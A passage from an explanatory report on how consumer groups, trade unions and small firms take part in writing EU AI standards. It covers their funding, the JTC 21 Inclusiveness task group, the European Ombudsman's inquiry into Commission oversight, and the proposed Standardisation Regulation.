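These sums cover all their standards work, of which AI is only a part. The money pays for technical work in the committees, policy contributions and awareness-raising. ANEC, ECOS and ETUC get operating grants, which support running costs, while SBS gets action grants for particular activities.

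ECOS mostly monitors the AI work, which leaves ANEC and ETUC to do the detailed work for civil society. Together they receive about €1.7 million a year for all their subjects combined. The small-firm owner in Gornet's study spent 300 hours a year on one working group. At an assumed €100 an hour, that time would cost €30,000, or 8% of ETUC's grant, and following three groups that closely would take about a quarter of the grant.

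The Commission's 2025 evaluation of Regulation 1025/2012 found that EU funding offsets most of the four organisations' costs, and that it grew between 2015 and 2023. Yet the evaluation also lists the length of the process and the cost of taking part among their main difficulties. Cost may remain a problem because grants cover the meetings an organisation attends but not the ones it has to skip. The other obstacles were the governance of standards bodies, a lack of awareness and skills in standardisation, patchy participation at national level, and trouble contributing to international standards.

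ECOS's *Mapping, analysis and recommendations for greater civil society inclusion in standardisation* (2025) points out that companies face the same costs but can treat them as an investment. A standard that suits a company's product helps the company sell it, whereas a consumer group has nothing to sell and does not recover what it spends.

Groups outside the four, such as 5Rights, Equinet and Algorithm Audit, do not receive these yearly grants. The Commission says it has also used project grants to help civil society and small firms take part. It cites one project under the EU's Single Market Programme but does not give the amount. StandICT.eu, another EU-funded programme, has paid fellowships to European experts working on IT standards, including AI standards. A fellowship can support an academic's committee work temporarily, but it does not provide a trade union with a permanent specialist.

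National committees decide the votes, and support for participation at the national level is uneven. According to figures cited by ECOS, 57% of Europe's national standards bodies give small firms and societal groups permanent places in their governing or advisory bodies, while 27% have no such arrangement. A place on a governing board does not include a place on the mirror committee for AI. ECOS wants member states to directly fund civil society's participation at the national level.

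ISO has a consumer policy committee, COPOLCO, which coordinates and trains consumer representatives and advises the ISO Council. It does not write standards, and workers and environmental groups have no equivalent committee. ISO's 2024 assessment found that consumer interests made up less than 1% of the stakeholders recorded in its technical bodies. The figure covers all of ISO's work, so the share in SC 42 could be different. ECOS has asked the Commission to look for ways to help the Annex III organisations with international work, which costs more because meetings can take place anywhere in the world.

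### The Inclusiveness task group

JTC 21 set up its Inclusiveness task group in January 2023, on the joint initiative of SBS and ETUC. The group began in working group 2 and later moved to working group 1, which advises on strategy, because inclusiveness concerns the whole committee. ETUC has chaired it from the start, and by February 2026 an ANEC representative had joined as co-chair. SBS, some civil society organisations, the Commission and a few industry representatives are active in its monthly meetings.

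The group's most visible product is the newsletter that ETUC coordinates, which reached its twelfth edition in December 2025. It covers SC 42 as well as JTC 21 and lists the drafts open for comment, which helps organisations without access to the committee's documents. But it had only about 500 subscribers when CEN and CENELEC described it to the Ombudsman.

After its questionnaire on who takes part in JTC 21, the task group proposed several measures to make the process more inclusive. The European Commission says the measures are on the same closed platform as the questionnaire results, so organisations that have not managed to join the committee cannot read them there.

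Societal groups and small firms also hold a few posts with more influence over the texts. SBS convenes working group 2, which handles risk management, quality management and conformity assessment, three of the main subjects in the Commission's request. This is probably the most important post that any Annex III organisation holds in JTC 21, but SBS is the one that represents businesses. ETUC and ANEC lead the task group, which does not draft standards. ANEC has set up its own task force on AI and consumers, which first met in April 2025.

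### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Corporate Europe Observatory's investigation led to the official inquiry. In May 2025 the group sent the Commission a legal paper it had commissioned, arguing that standard-setting must follow the rule of law, including transparency and rights to participate. On the same day it asked for the affiliations of JTC 21's experts and the agendas and minutes of working group 2. It complained to the Ombudsman on 16 July, six weeks before the Commission replied that it held no such documents. The group did not use its right to ask the Commission to reconsider.

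The complaint demanded that the Commission publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants disclose their clients, open up minutes and working documents, and do more to balance the interests represented. The group cited as a model the rules for the Commission's expert groups, which advise it on new laws and policies.

On 26 September 2025 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened case 1974/2025/MIK and sent the Commission 13 questions about its oversight of the standard-setting process, transparency and inclusiveness. The Commission had earlier said that it was not responsible for what the standards bodies produce or how they produce it. Anjinho found this "difficult to reconcile with recent case law". She also asked to inspect the Commission's reviews of the drafts and a list of JTC 21's members with their affiliations.

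The European Commission replied on 12 February 2026, four weeks after the deadline. It now accepted that it has a "central role" before, during and after the drafting, though it still left the technical content to the standards bodies. As evidence of oversight, it cited a February 2025 review of all the draft AI standards. About a dozen officials took part and found problems with the drafts' level of detail, structure and scope, and with how they fitted together. CEN and CENELEC must also report every six months on their work, including what they have done to help small firms and societal groups participate.

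This is fairly substantial oversight of the texts. The review criteria in the reply include consistency with EU law, clarity and reproducible tests. None of them concerns who wrote the standard, so one drafted entirely by a single industry could meet them all.

The Commission rejected the expert-group rules partly because the conflict-of-interest declaration would exclude AI providers. It also said that CEN and CENELEC are private organisations that set their own procedures, and that someone would have to assess how publishing the membership and documents would affect their business model.

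The conflict-of-interest argument is sound but limited. Corporate Europe Observatory's four demands did not include removing companies, and disclosing that an expert works for Microsoft would not stop her from taking part. The commercial argument has some force for drafts, which national bodies sell, but hardly any for a list of employers. In January 2025 the Commission also cited data protection as a reason to keep minutes from the public. The committee could address much of that concern by publishing the number of experts from each company without naming them.

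In her letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), the European Ombudsman wrote that the Commission's reply had clarified its monitoring and its efforts on inclusiveness, but transparency remained unresolved. She noted that the Court of Justice had required access to finished standards but had not decided whether the public interest might also require access to minutes and lists of participants. The Commission had read the same judgment as ruling out such a requirement. The Ombudsman asked for a meeting before 16 June to discuss whether the Commission has legal means to demand more openness from the standards bodies.

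The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 with a finding of no maladministration. In *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, and that the standards go through "meaningful substantive review" before it approves them. She also noted its work to increase civil society's participation. But she stressed that transparency matters for any measure that plays a key role in implementing EU law. She encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the standards bodies' procedures more transparent, and suggested ways to do so.

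The Ombudsman cleared the Commission, but the office's news item two days later was titled *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). The decision concerns the Commission's conduct, because the Ombudsman supervises EU institutions and has no authority over CEN and CENELEC. It is therefore weak evidence on whether companies dominate JTC 21.

Her suggestions do not bind the Commission either. If it wants to act on them, it has some leverage because it writes the requests for standards and helps fund the standards bodies. It could, for example, try to make publishing affiliations a condition of a future request.

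### The proposed Standardisation Regulation

By the time the Ombudsman decided the case, the Commission had already proposed to replace Regulation 1025/2012. Its consultation in autumn 2025, reproduced in ECOS's *Public Consultation on the proposal for a revision* (2025), named balanced participation as one of the system's main problems, along with slowness, access to standards and the EU's influence on international work. Speed and competitiveness seem to have been the stronger motives. At a hearing in March 2026, summarised in the EESC's *Revision of the EU Standardisation Framework* (2026), the official in charge of standards policy called the revision a core element of the Competitiveness Compass, the Commission's economic strategy. (The EESC is an EU advisory body of employers, workers and other groups.)

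The Commission published the proposal on 6 October 2026. It aims to cut the average time to develop a standard from six years to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). European and national standards bodies would have stronger duties to ensure that small firms, civil society, academics and public authorities can participate. They would also face new transparency and accountability requirements.

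The duty on national bodies could matter most, because civil society has so few seats on the mirror committees for which figures exist. Its effect will depend on what happens when a committee remains unbalanced. The imbalance has persisted even though the current regulation already has an article on stakeholder participation. An EU regulation also cannot bind BSI, the British standards body, which still belongs to CEN although the UK has left the EU.

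The proposal would write the Court's rulings on free access into law and put standards developed under EU law in dedicated repositories. This would help small companies that now have to buy the standards they follow. Researchers and campaigners could also check finished standards, but they could not learn from the final text who proposed a clause or which alternatives the working group rejected.

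Several of the measures meant to save time could make participation harder. The Commission could ask other standards organisations to contribute when a need is urgent or highly specialised, so a consumer group might have to gain access to another organisation. Companies could use interim results to help show that they comply with the law, so the group might have to comment before companies start relying on an unfinished text. The proposal would also set clearer deadlines and clarify when the Commission may use common specifications. That might make common specifications a more credible threat when a committee is late, but it would not settle who should write them.

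Before the proposal, ANEC warned that faster procedures must not weaken inclusiveness or transparency. It wanted focused amendments to the existing system, with clearer requests from the Commission and a permanent multidisciplinary team to assess the standards. The Commission has proposed an Expert Centre on European Standardisation, but its stated role is strategic steering and coordination, which is different from checking whether a draft standard protects consumers.

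Other organisations have welcomed the plan. In *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026), OpenForum Europe, which promotes open source software, says it expects open source organisations to benefit significantly. SBS and two other business associations support the objectives. However, SBS's *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026) calls for stronger representation of small firms, even though the Commission presented their wider participation as one of the proposal's main benefits.

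The Parliament and the Council still have to examine the proposal and may change it. The AI Act's duties for stand-alone high-risk systems apply from 2 December 2027, so JTC 21 will probably write most of its first standards under the existing rules.

### Whether participation can be enough

More funding, the task group and the proposed duties would all bring more people into the existing process. Supporters of these measures believe that a private committee can legitimately write rules with legal effects if the people affected have a fair part in writing them. There is also a practical case for including these people, since a trade union may know how a warehouse uses software that ranks workers when an engineer at the company selling it does not.

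Balance is hard to define, however. Nobody has established what share of seats consumers or workers should have, and the funded organisations do not cover everyone. For example, the AI Act's high-risk rules also protect people whose asylum claims are assessed using AI, but none of the four Annex III organisations exists to represent them. Even a committee that included every group would have no electoral mandate.

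Some critics therefore object to private bodies making value choices at all, however well balanced those bodies are. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, argue that relying too heavily on industry self-regulation fails to hold AI companies to democratic demands. They object to private bodies choosing the goals, but would still give private organisations a large role. Governments would set the required outcomes, and AI companies would have to buy oversight from licensed private regulators, which would compete to find the best methods.

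ANEC takes part in JTC 21 and shares some of this concern. It says standardisation must remain a technical tool that follows political decisions, and that the Commission should keep final responsibility for ensuring that standards respect the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights.

The Ada Lovelace Institute has suggested two ways to move decisions to public bodies. The Commission could write common specifications for safety and rights concerns that harmonised standards leave out. A proposed AI benchmarking institute could address questions that JTC 21 avoids or answers badly, and supplement the committee's rules on procedure and documentation with more substantive standards. Experts at the University of Birmingham have proposed a second, public track.

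Any such division requires someone to separate the value choices from the technical ones. Suppose a standard covers software that screens job applicants. An engineer can explain how to measure the difference in rejection rates between older and younger applicants, and how much data the test needs. A legislature or public authority should decide how large a difference is acceptable. But choosing the measure is also partly a value judgement, because software that rejects both groups at the same rate may still wrongly reject qualified older applicants more often than qualified younger ones. A private committee that chooses the measure therefore makes part of the value judgement, even if a public body sets the limit.

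Public bodies have weaknesses too. European Commission officials are unelected, companies lobby them, and they would need the technical expertise whose scarcity has delayed JTC 21. The Commission also values standards as a consensus between industry and society, and in February 2026 it preferred to fill gaps with guidance. Common specifications would at least have an identifiable public author that critics could hold responsible for a bad choice. Consumer groups and unions would still need money and experts to influence the text.
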